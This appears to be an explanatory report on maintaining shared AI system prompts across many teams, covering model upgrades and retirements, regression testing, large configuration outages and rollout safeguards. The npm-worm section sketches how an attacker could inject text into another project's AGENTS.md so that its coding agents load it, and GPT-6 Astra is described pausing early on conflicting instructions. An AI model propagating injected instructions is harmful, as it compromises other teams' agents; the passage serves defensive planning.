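A correction can also stop working. The line "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking before it answered. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes tests in which such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Thinking counts toward the maximum response length that a developer sets. If a team relied on the line to stay under a low maximum, Fable 5.2 may use the whole allowance on thinking and return no text.

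Models also differ in how they handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may cause it to pause early. Earlier models were more likely to make an assumption and continue. A contradiction between two files could therefore cause no trouble until the company upgrades, and then leave every unattended agent waiting for an answer.

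These changes don't require any loss of ability. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), a study of tests written inside program code, reports that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all left the tests out of their Rust programs, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. All four models could write correct Rust. With a similar kind of test in Python, Claude Haiku 3 kept every one, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept every one.

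### Silent updates and announced retirements

Software that uses a model has to name it. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes a fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from an alias, such as gpt-4o, which the vendor can point to a newer version at any time. When software uses an alias, the model and its safety filters can change without notice. Version pinning, which means naming a fixed version, avoids this for as long as the vendor offers that version.

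An unannounced model update does not appear in the customer's records. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an update, the assistant occasionally ignores the instruction. No error appears, and satisfaction scores fall for weeks before anyone identifies the pattern. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists similar warning signs, including a sudden change in performance figures without a corresponding change to the application.

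Neither source measures how often vendors make silent updates, which is hard to establish from outside. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou provided early large-scale evidence in 2023 that ChatGPT's behavior changed between dated versions. The 2023 study is now mainly of historical interest.

Vendors announce model retirements in advance, and every request to a model fails after its shutdown date. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and that Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

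Retiring a model can cause both an outage and a slight change in behavior, which is harder to notice. A company that switches models before the retirement deadline avoids the outage, but it still has to find out how the new model responds to its old prompt.

### How projects respond to a retirement

Kim searched public code on GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a project) that moved away from models and services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were retiring, and matched 5,139 commits to an official retirement. For models and services that had already been shut down, Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown.

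The raw figure was 72%. Two coders checked a sample of 300 commits and judged 62% to be genuine migrations. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so correcting for them raised the estimate.

A late migration doesn't always mean that a product had stopped working. The coders classified 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs, 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Only about a third of all migrations (0.82 × 0.40) were therefore clearly repairs after a failure. Kim's abstract overstates this by describing the late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail.

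Most projects apparently changed the model's name and kept the old prompt, with no recorded check of how the two worked together. Only 8% of the matched commits changed prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Developers may have run tests without mentioning them, and 11% of commits added a line of checking code.

Some outright failures looked like quiet changes in behavior. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the error caused by the model's retirement, for example by returning an empty result or an apologetic chat message. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

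Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, about 13% of migrations were late. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring models, and 89% of those migrations were late. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice lowers the odds of a late migration by more than 60%.

This estimate is less certain than the thousands of commits suggest, because all the projects leaving a given model had the same notice. Across the 13 retirements that Kim could compare, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53 (p = 0.06). OpenAI gave six months' notice for one preview model, but 97% of migrations were late. The Assistants API was also a special case, because leaving it meant rewriting code, which gave developers a reason to plan ahead that changing a name would not have.

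Public code is also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Kim's search found only projects whose commit messages named the retired model, so it missed private code and many abandoned projects. It would also miss a prompt that an administrator keeps in a settings page. Popular projects were late about as often as obscure ones, so having more users doesn't seem to make developers migrate earlier. A company whose IT department tracks retirement dates might be late much less often.

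### Correct answers that a newer model gets wrong

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept prompts fixed and changed only the model. The models graded from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human ones. They counted a regression whenever the older model matched the human grade exactly and the newer one did not.

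With UMBRELA, the simpler of the two prompts, the model considers the query and passage, then gives a grade. EXAM uses a rubric, for which a model first writes a set of questions for each query. The model being tested then rates from 0 to 5 how well the passage answers each question, and the ratings determine the grade. The questions stayed the same for every model in a family.

| Upgrade | Regressions, simple prompt | Regressions, rubric |
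|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 11.5% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but their other results are consistent only with a share of all grades. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time and GPT-5 Mini about 37%, a drop of 21 points. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered accuracy by at most 16 points. The upgrade therefore made nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades incorrect.

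The Gemini upgrade improved accuracy with both prompts, but some grades that had been correct became wrong. This happened to more than twice as many grades with the rubric as with the simple prompt, and the rubric also did worse in most of the other upgrades. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the rubric has more steps. A slight change in how the model rates one question can change the final grade.

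The researchers looked for causes by having Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini models on thousands of regressions. In 18% of the rubric's regressions, the newer model reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. This happened in under 1% of the simple prompt's regressions. In another third of the rubric's regressions, the newer model was too strict and graded slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. These diagnoses are tentative because one Gemini model was judging others and the researchers checked only 50 by hand.

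The GPT upgrade had the opposite result, perhaps because the rubric's explicit questions guided a model whose general judgments of relevance had changed. Detailed prompts may therefore be more vulnerable to small upgrades but offer some protection in drastic ones. A twelve-step refund procedure in a shared prompt is detailed like the rubric, so it probably needs more careful testing after a minor upgrade than an instruction such as "Always respond in formal English."

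Some regressions could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs and got almost the same totals, but individual answers can change even when totals don't. Xu and Wu addressed this by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

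Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points. The success rate clearly rose on 11.3% of the questions and clearly fell on 8.3%. In all nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons, success rates rose on some questions and fell on others. They chose tests with many questions that the models passed only some of the time, so routine office work would probably show fewer changes.

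When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same test fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. Someone reading the answers might notice nothing wrong, but a program that requires an exact format could reject them.

### An unchanged average with one team's work failing

Suppose a company tests its shared prompt on 100 tasks from each of 30 teams. The invoicing team feeds the answers into a program that accepts only one format, while people read the other teams' answers. The company then moves everyone to a new model that is slightly better at most tasks but often adds a sentence before the answer.

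| | Passed on the old model | Passed on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 29 other teams | 90 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Invoicing team | 90 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| All 30 teams | 2,700 of 3,000 (90%) | 2,700 of 3,000 (90%) |

The other 29 teams gain 58 passes in total and the invoicing team loses 58, so the average stays at exactly 90%. An administrator who looks only at the average would approve the upgrade, and most of the invoicing team's work would fail the next day.

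Separate results for each team would reveal the problem if each team contributed enough tasks. With ten tasks per team, a team that normally passes 90% of its tasks would pass seven or fewer about 7% of the time by chance. Among 30 such teams, about two would appear to do worse even if the new model were no different.

### Migrating a prompt step by step

Tursio makes a search product that turns questions in ordinary English into database queries, and built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI soon gave three months' notice that it would retire that model too, and Tursio then moved to GPT-4.1.

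Tursio's prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, but 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. When a question asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the sorting that the earlier model had inferred. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not interpret.

The company developed this procedure:

1. Run a set of migration tests on the new model with the old prompts, and record which tasks fail.
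2. Rewrite the prompts for the failed tasks.
3. Consult the vendor's prompting guide for the new model while rewriting.
4. Run the migration tests again, and keep revising until they all pass.
5. Run the regression tests that cover customers' current work. If any fail, add to the migration tests and start again.

The migration tests contain 110 questions based on real customer use. Easy questions, such as "Show top 3 city by lineitem count before Dec 2003," state the request explicitly. Moderate ones reword the easy ones, with a preference for questions that have caused failures before. Hard ones require the model to infer something, such as how to filter for "over last two months".

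Running the old prompts on the new model, before editing them, shows which problems come from the model. Badagi and colleagues recommend this order because a team that changes the model and the prompt together can't easily tell which one caused a failure.

One of Tursio's old prompts gave the model two short rules and some examples for extracting filters from a question. The new version specified the exact output format, including what to return if there were no filters, and told the model to infer columns that a question only implied. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

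Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that the procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. Some of the time may have been saved because the staff already knew what tended to fail. A perfect score is also less impressive on tests that guided the rewriting than on new questions.

Tursio mostly needed to know whether a database query was correct. A company whose shared prompt sets the tone or lists topics to decline would need other tests. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) also measured refusals and style when choosing a replacement model for a question-answering service with 5.3 million interactions a month. They calibrated automatic scoring with a limited number of human judgments, which makes such tests affordable.

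A prompt rewritten for one model may not suit the next. GPT-4.1 needed longer and more explicit prompts, but for GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended starting with the smallest prompt that still worked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, short prompts that described the desired outcome tended to work better than long ones that prescribed the process.

### One text for several models

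Tursio could tune its prompts for one model at a time because it controlled the whole product. Thirty teams that share a prompt may use different models because some need a cheaper one, others buy from another vendor, and a few have not yet upgraded.

Different models can need opposite instructions. Anthropic advises limiting how often Opus 5 delegates work to other agents, because it delegates more readily than earlier Claude models. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less than a company wants, and supplies a prompt that encourages it to delegate more. A shared prompt that included this encouragement could speed up work for teams on Astra but run up unnecessary costs for those on Opus 5.

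Anthropic writes a separate prompt for each model in its chat apps, as Willison (2026) notes. In Claude Code, the prompt for Opus 4.8 was 830 words, down from 2,686, according to a copy captured for Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*. A company that uses the organization text box in Claude's apps has one text for everyone, so it must either leave out anything that suits only some models or accept worse results for some teams.

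Upgrades are harder to manage when teams make them at different times. If only ten of thirty teams have moved to a new model, an edit that fixes the prompt for them may break it for the rest. The prompt's owner has to test every edit on both models until the last team moves. A team that switches models without telling the owner can cause a failure that the owner has no reason to look for.

Sharing a prompt can still save a lot of work. If each migration takes two weeks, 30 teams with their own prompts would spend 60 weeks in total. One owner adapting a shared prompt to four models would spend about eight weeks, assuming that one text can serve all four.

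A silent update to the model behind an alias affects every team using that alias at once, so several teams can fail together because of a change nobody in the company made. If teams using the same prompt with other models have no new problems, the administrator has reason to suspect the model, although differences in the teams' tasks could also explain the result.

Claude Code's "/doctor prompt-audit" command can find some outdated instructions. Claude searches the instruction files for text written for older models, references to files or commands that no longer exist, and contradictions between files. It proposes edits but changes nothing until the user asks. Anthropic does not list the organization's centrally installed file among those the audit covers by default, but an administrator can direct the audit to a particular file.

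The audit relies on Claude's reading of the text, so it can flag a suspicious line but doesn't show whether the line harms anyone's work. An instruction to double-check everything may look outdated to an administrator whose team uses Opus 5, while teams on an older model still need it.

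## Evidence from shared configuration in software

Shared prompts are only a few years old, but companies have run large numbers of computers on identical software and settings for decades. Engineers call this a configuration monoculture, and the systems in it share any faults in the common software or settings. Security experts have argued since at least 2003 about whether the risk is worth taking. Several companies have published detailed accounts of outages in which one bad file stopped systems around the world.

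### The argument over Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against monoculture in *CyberInsecurity*, when Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. They pointed to Slammer and Nimda, which were worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next). These spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much" about the next computer, which almost certainly had the same flaw as the last.

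Spare machines protect against random faults, such as a dead disk, but only spares that run a different kind of system protect against a worm, because identical spares have the flaw it exploits. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. The same reasoning applies to 30 teams that share one prompt. If the prompt contains a bad sentence, any team that takes over another's work has that sentence too.

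Critics replied that diversity is expensive. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith observes that an airline standardizes its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) added that a company can reduce the danger by installing security fixes promptly, and that a second operating system gives its staff a second set of flaws to watch for.

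Releasing a fix quickly helps only if people install it. Geer and colleagues noted that when the Slammer worm struck, a fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. On this point, the evidence favors shared prompts that the software fetches from a central source.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the argument of the original report, which he had co-written seven years earlier. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, one system secured by experts is safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Third, two systems provide very little diversity, and an attacker who needs only one way in now has two to try. Schneier still thought monoculture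 was dangerous, but he thought protecting existing systems was more important.

The third flaw matters only for some kinds of harm. It takes only one team's agent to leak the customer list, and 30 separately written prompts give an attacker 30 prompts to try. Separate prompts do help when the harm comes from many teams failing together, as with wrong prices.

If the 30 teams are split evenly between two prompts that fail independently, each failure stops 15 teams. If harm grows with the square of the number of teams stopped, as in the earlier example, each failure does a quarter of the harm. Two prompts can fail instead of one, so the expected harm falls by about half. But if maintaining two prompts with the same staff makes each twice as likely to fail, the gain disappears.

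### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. The program on each computer, called a sensor, changes only when CrowdStrike releases a new version. Between releases, the company sends detection rules to the sensor as data files, not code.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a sensor release that February introduced a type of rule with 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because every test and every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st position, which accepted any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing input. Twelve automated test cases and a March stress test passed, and the four rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers that spring worked as expected.

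On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st input. The company's validator, a program that checks new rules, relied on a definition that listed 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. Because the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine.

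CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the file's release to 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal to 05:27, 78 minutes later. In that time the file crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services.

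Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the repair as starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the file. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the rule files, so customers with older sensors received the bad rule along with everyone else. Their computers crashed if the sensor dated from February or later.

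### Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025

Google's outage also began with code that did no harm until certain data arrived. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full report. A program called Service Control checks that each request to a Google service is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added code for a new quota check and released it region by region. Nobody saw a problem, because the code would run only when a policy needed it.

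On June 12, an automated update added such a policy with some fields left blank, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The May release had included a "red-button" for turning off the new check, and within 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which copies Google's first summary, shows every region except us-central1 recovering within about two hours. In us-central1, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and the incident lasted three hours. Google's report doesn't give the number of customers affected, but TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*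 (2025) lists Gmail, Google Drive and Spotify among the services that had trouble.

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and screens out automated visitors, or bots. A machine-learning model scores each request using a list of features, which Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes to keep up with new bots. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on November 18 its engineers changed the access permissions on the database behind the list. The query that builds the list didn't specify which part of the database to use, because until then only one part had been visible. After the change, the query returned results from a second part as well, which filled the list with duplicates. The program that reads the list had room for 200 features, more than three times the number in use, and it crashed when the list exceeded that limit.

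The permission change was reaching the database gradually, so some of the lists generated every five minutes were good and others were bad. Websites failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the errors within three minutes, but the engineers took about two hours to become confident that the list was the cause. They then restored an old one. A shared prompt could cause similar confusion if some sessions load a new version while others still have the old one, because an administrator who tries to reproduce a user's complaint may get a different version from the one the user had.

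| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that changed | Detection rules | Quota policy | List of bot features |
| Fault in the data | A 21st input that the software didn't supply | Blank fields | More than 200 features |
| Known reach | 8.5 million computers | Every region | Most core traffic |
| Bad data withdrawn or bypassed | 78 minutes | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| Recovery | About 99% after ten days | 3 hours | 5.6 hours |

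All three companies released code in stages but sent data everywhere at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) calls this "a serious gap". New Cloudflare software goes first to employees, then to a growing share of customers, while a changed setting reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds. Less than three weeks after the November outage, another instant change stopped 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

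These cases are poor evidence of how often shared configuration fails. Cloudflare would produce about 105,000 lists a year at one every five minutes, and it described the November outage as its worst since 2019. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare also had to update quickly to keep up with attackers. Slower updates would have left customers exposed, and that exposure would not appear in any outage report.

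### A worm in a trusted registry

Attackers can also exploit trust in a shared source, as the Amazon Q release showed. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used that trust to spread by itself through npm, the registry where JavaScript programmers mostly get packages of other people's code. The attackers added code to several packages. When a developer installed one, the code searched the developer's computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of that developer's packages, which could spread the worm to anyone who installed them.

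The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed them from the registry, but removing them could not delete already installed copies or recover stolen passwords.

The worm could spread without deceiving each developer separately because they had already decided to trust a package, and their tools acted on that decision when a new version appeared. Teams that load a shared prompt trust its source in the same way. A bad sentence in a prompt normally reaches everyone who loads that prompt and no one else. But if a coding agent has permission to edit another project's AGENTS.md file, an attacker could inject an instruction to copy their text there, and that project's agents would load it in their next session.

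### Whether different systems fail separately

Operating systems provide some of the best evidence that diversity reduces shared flaws. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) concerns critical services that run on several computers and keep working if an attacker takes over a minority of them. A service with four computers can tolerate the loss of one. An attacker can use a single unknown flaw against all four if they run the same operating system, but needs two flaws to compromise the service if their operating systems have none in common.

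Garcia and colleagues counted how many flaws reported in the US government's vulnerability database from 1994 to 2011 affected more than one of 11 operating systems. Most pairs of systems shared few flaws. The researchers assumed that a single attack would work on every system with a given flaw, which probably made diversity look less useful than it was. The database is limited as evidence, and a count of reported flaws doesn't measure how often attackers used them.

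Garcia and colleagues also describe earlier research on four database products, in which few bugs affected more than one product and none made more than two fail together. Other researchers found that old versions of the web server Apache and the database MySQL kept sharing newly discovered flaws with later versions, because the versions shared code. Similarly, if thirty teams each adapt the same prompt template, their prompts would look different but could still contain the template's mistakes.

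The CrowdStrike outage is an example of diversity limiting damage. Macs and Linux machines were unharmed because the update was only for Windows, so a company with a mixture of computers would have kept some of them working. It would also have paid to maintain that mixture in years without an outage.

None of this strongly supports giving every team its own prompt. Different companies and volunteers wrote much of the code in these operating systems separately, whereas a company's prompts usually run on one or two models. Thirty prompts on one model are more like thirty settings files on one operating system than thirty operating systems. In the more relevant programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing prompting strategies hardly made failures more independent.

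The case for a standard configuration relies more on experience than on measurement. In October 2007, 18 speakers from universities and industry met to advise the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The report of their workshop, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates attacks by what they exploit:

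- A configuration attack exploits a computer that somebody has set up badly. One configuration that experts have built and locked is a good defense.
- A technology attack exploits a flaw in the software itself, and identical computers make it worse.
- A trust attack starts from one compromised computer and spreads to others that trust it. Here a mixture of systems is a disadvantage, because any weak one lets the attacker in.

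The first point is partly arithmetic. If each of 30 computers has a 98% chance of being set up correctly, all 30 are correct only about 55% of the time. The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead because participants believed configuration errors were the largest source of weakness, though they had no data on whether this was true.

A shared prompt probably has similarly mixed effects. A careful owner can close gaps in the wording that some of 30 teams writing their own prompts would leave open, but can do much less about a document that exploits a weakness in the model. If agents accept each other's work without checking it, one team's weak prompt can also expose the other teams' agents.

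The workshop also recommended artificial diversity, which makes each copy of a standard system slightly different while trying to keep the benefits of standardization. Windows Vista, for example, shuffled where parts of the operating system sat in memory, so an attack that relied on a particular location would usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture combined with such techniques is a sensible defense.

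Prompts have no good equivalent to rearranging a program's memory, which doesn't change what the program does when nobody is attacking it. A company could have an AI reword the shared prompt for each team, but nobody can guarantee that a model will respond to the new wording as it did to the old. In some of the tests described earlier, even small changes in phrasing affected how often models followed a rule.

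### How a bad prompt differs from a bad file

Shared prompts have the same two features that made the outages from these files so large. Every recipient accepts whatever the source sends, and the text often bypasses the checks that a company applies to code. A change to McKinsey's Lilli prompts, for example, could have bypassed them. The case for slower releases is at least as strong for prompts. Cloudflare has to keep up with attackers, yet it admits that changing its whole network almost instantly "is rarely necessary". A company that wants a more formal tone can usually wait a few days.

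Automatic checks are much less useful for prompts than for configuration files. A few lines of code could have caught each of the three faulty files by counting the inputs, looking for blank fields or measuring the list. Anthropic's 25-word limit was a correct English sentence, so no program could have rejected it for its form. A program can still check whether a prompt is missing, too long or different from the version its owner approved. That last check would have caught the retired instructions that returned to Grok's prompt.

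Checking a prompt also requires judgment, and a reviewer can make the same mistake as the author. CrowdStrike's validator missed the bad rule because it relied on the same wrong definition as the rule. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this problem by dividing the share of the builder's own flaws that a checker misses by the share it misses of flaws from elsewhere. Suppose a builder makes a mistake in 10% of edits and a checker misses 10% of mistakes from other sources. About 1% of edits would then contain a mistake that the checker misses if the ratio is 1, and about 5% would if the ratio is 5.

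Ghanem lists shared system prompts among the factors that can raise the ratio when AI systems build, defend and test the same software, although nobody has yet measured the effect across all three roles. An owner who asks the company's own assistant to review an edit to the shared prompt should therefore be cautious, because the assistant reads that prompt too and may accept its assumptions.

#### Crashes and changed odds

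The failures differ most in how they look. Two versions of Cloudflare's traffic software received the same bad list. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many human visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

An assistant with a faulty prompt usually still answers, but more of its answers are wrong. This makes it harder to benefit from a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small share of users first and then to more.

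Suppose the company described earlier, whose staff start 2,500 AI sessions an hour, tries an edit on 1% of them. If the edit breaks every session, all 25 fail in the first hour and the company can stop the trial. An edit that lowers the success rate from 80% to 77% would produce about six failures in that hour instead of the usual five. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the company would need results from roughly 1,500 sessions, which would take seven and a half working days.

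Automatic recovery has the same limitation. According to Cloudflare's follow-up to *Code Orange*, the company now releases most configuration changes gradually, and software that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. A model can read almost any text, so a bad prompt wouldn't trigger this fallback.

The contrast between obvious configuration failures and subtle prompt failures has exceptions. Grok's antisemitic posts were as obvious as a crash, and a faulty configuration file can cause subtle damage for months without anyone reporting it publicly.

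#### The program that reads the text

A configuration file's effect depends on the software that reads it, just as a prompt's effect depends on the model. CrowdStrike's rule was harmless to sensors from before February, and Cloudflare's list affected two versions of one program differently. But an engineer can read the software and work out what a given file will do. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a model and a new sentence in its prompt, so the only way to find out is to test the two together.

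The outages also show that a fault can go unnoticed for weeks or months. CrowdStrike's mismatch was in customers' computers for almost five months before a rule exposed it, and Google's faulty code was in place for two weeks before it failed. Earlier successes were weak evidence of safety because none of them had used the broken part. A shared prompt can contain a similar fault, such as Grok's instruction to match the tone of a post. Tests that repeat the usual requests will keep passing despite such a fault, so testing needs to include situations in which the prompt's rules would matter.

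#### Undoing the damage

All three companies stopped the problem from spreading by withdrawing or bypassing the latest data, while the older weakness remained in their code. An administrator can often do the same with a prompt by restoring the previous version, even if nobody yet understands why the new one was harmful, provided the model hasn't changed in the meantime.

A bad prompt is easier to replace than CrowdStrike's faulty update was. The computers that crashed could not simply download the correction, so people had to fix them individually, whereas an assistant with a bad prompt still runs and can load a better one. But unlike a crashed computer, an agent keeps working while its prompt is wrong. By the time an administrator corrects the text, the agent may have sent the wrong refunds or deleted files, and restoring the prompt does not undo those actions.

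Repairs also take longer when they depend on the system that has failed. Cloudflare's own security software kept some staff from the tools they needed, and Google could not post a public notice for about an hour because its status page was down too. A company that asks its AI assistant to investigate a fault in the shared prompt may have a less obvious version of this problem, because the assistant would still respond but would be working under the faulty instructions.

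## Ways to limit how far a failure spreads

A company can make bad edits rarer, send each edit to fewer teams at first, or find and withdraw the bad ones sooner. Most safeguards do only one of these well, and many also delay good edits.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner and review | Careless or unauthorized edits | Waiting for approval |
| Tests on every model in use | Edits that harm one model or one kind of task | Writing and running the tasks |
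| Staged rollout | Faults that the tests miss | Slower fixes |
| Version pinning | Unexpected changes to a prompt or model | Missed fixes |
| Rapid reversal | Faults that somebody has noticed | Keeping tested older versions |
| Short common core | Edits that reach teams they don't concern | More local text to maintain |
| Enforced settings | Instructions that the model ignores | Blocked work when a setting is wrong |
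| Different prompts for checkers | Mistakes that author and checker share | A second prompt to maintain |

### Anthropic's measures after April 2026

After a 25-word limit in the system prompt made Claude Code worse at programming, Anthropic promised tighter controls. It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt edit, keep removing lines one at a time to learn what each did, and use new tools to review and audit changes. Instructions meant for one model would load only for that model. An edit that might make the model less capable would also require a waiting period, a larger set of evaluations and a gradual release.

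The broader evaluations address the April mistake most directly, since one of them eventually revealed the drop in scores. Restricting the line to Opus 4.7 would have protected users of the two older models but not users of Opus 4.7, which also scored worse with it. Anthropic put the rule about model-specific instructions in a CLAUDE.md file, so this safeguard is itself a shared instruction that an agent can ignore.

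Anthropic's staff have since described the process in more detail than its results. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar in July. By then the system prompt had an owner who had to approve every change, and each model had its own prompt. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure an edit improved the output, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". The team was turning user complaints into tests, such as one for whether Claude stops after two parts of a five-part job to ask if it should continue.

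The best figures cover all of Claude Code's software, not just its prompts. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share of them that engineers later reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, engineers still reverted 20% more changes than before. The revert figures also leave out faults that nobody noticed.

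### What review can catch

According to Osmani and colleagues, every change to Claude Code passes automated tests, a review by AI agents and a separate security review. A classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some files always require a person's approval. This reserves human attention for risky changes, but it depends on the classifier identifying them correctly.

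GitLab has considered a simpler process for prompts in its own products. Its *Code Review process for Prompt Engineering* notes that engineers had no set steps to follow before merging a prompt. It proposes that the engineer making the change attach evaluation results and that any backend maintainer can approve it. Changes would rarely have to wait for one particular person, but the maintainer who approves a change may not know what other teams need from the prompt.

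Review doesn't catch every fault. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in March passed multiple human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. Opus 4.7 found the bug when engineers later gave it the faulty code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better reviewers will presumably catch more bugs of this kind, but a reviewer of the 25-word limit could only have recommended testing it.

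Letting everyone read the shared prompt gives its owner more reviewers for little extra effort. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts, including past versions, as Willison notes. It had not published the Claude Code prompt by July, so Willison had to intercept it to read it. If a company lets every employee read its prompt, however, the prompt can leak more easily to attackers.

### How many tasks a test needs

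Suppose an edit lowers an assistant's success rate from 80% to 77%. A company gives one set of tasks to the old prompt and a different set to the new one. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Each version then needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940 tasks

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The trial described earlier needed only about 1,500 sessions because the company already knew its normal success rate. With 100 tasks per version, the chance of detection is about 8%, just above the 5% false-alarm rate.

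Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number needed. Suppose 1,000 tasks give these results:

| | Passed with new prompt | Failed with new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with old prompt | 700 | 100 |
| Failed with old prompt | 70 | 130 |

The success rates are again 80% and 77%, but 830 tasks had the same result both times because they were either easy or too hard. Testing both prompts on the same set prevents one from receiving more of the easy tasks by luck, as could happen with separate sets. The company only has to judge whether the difference between 100 new failures and 70 new successes could be chance.

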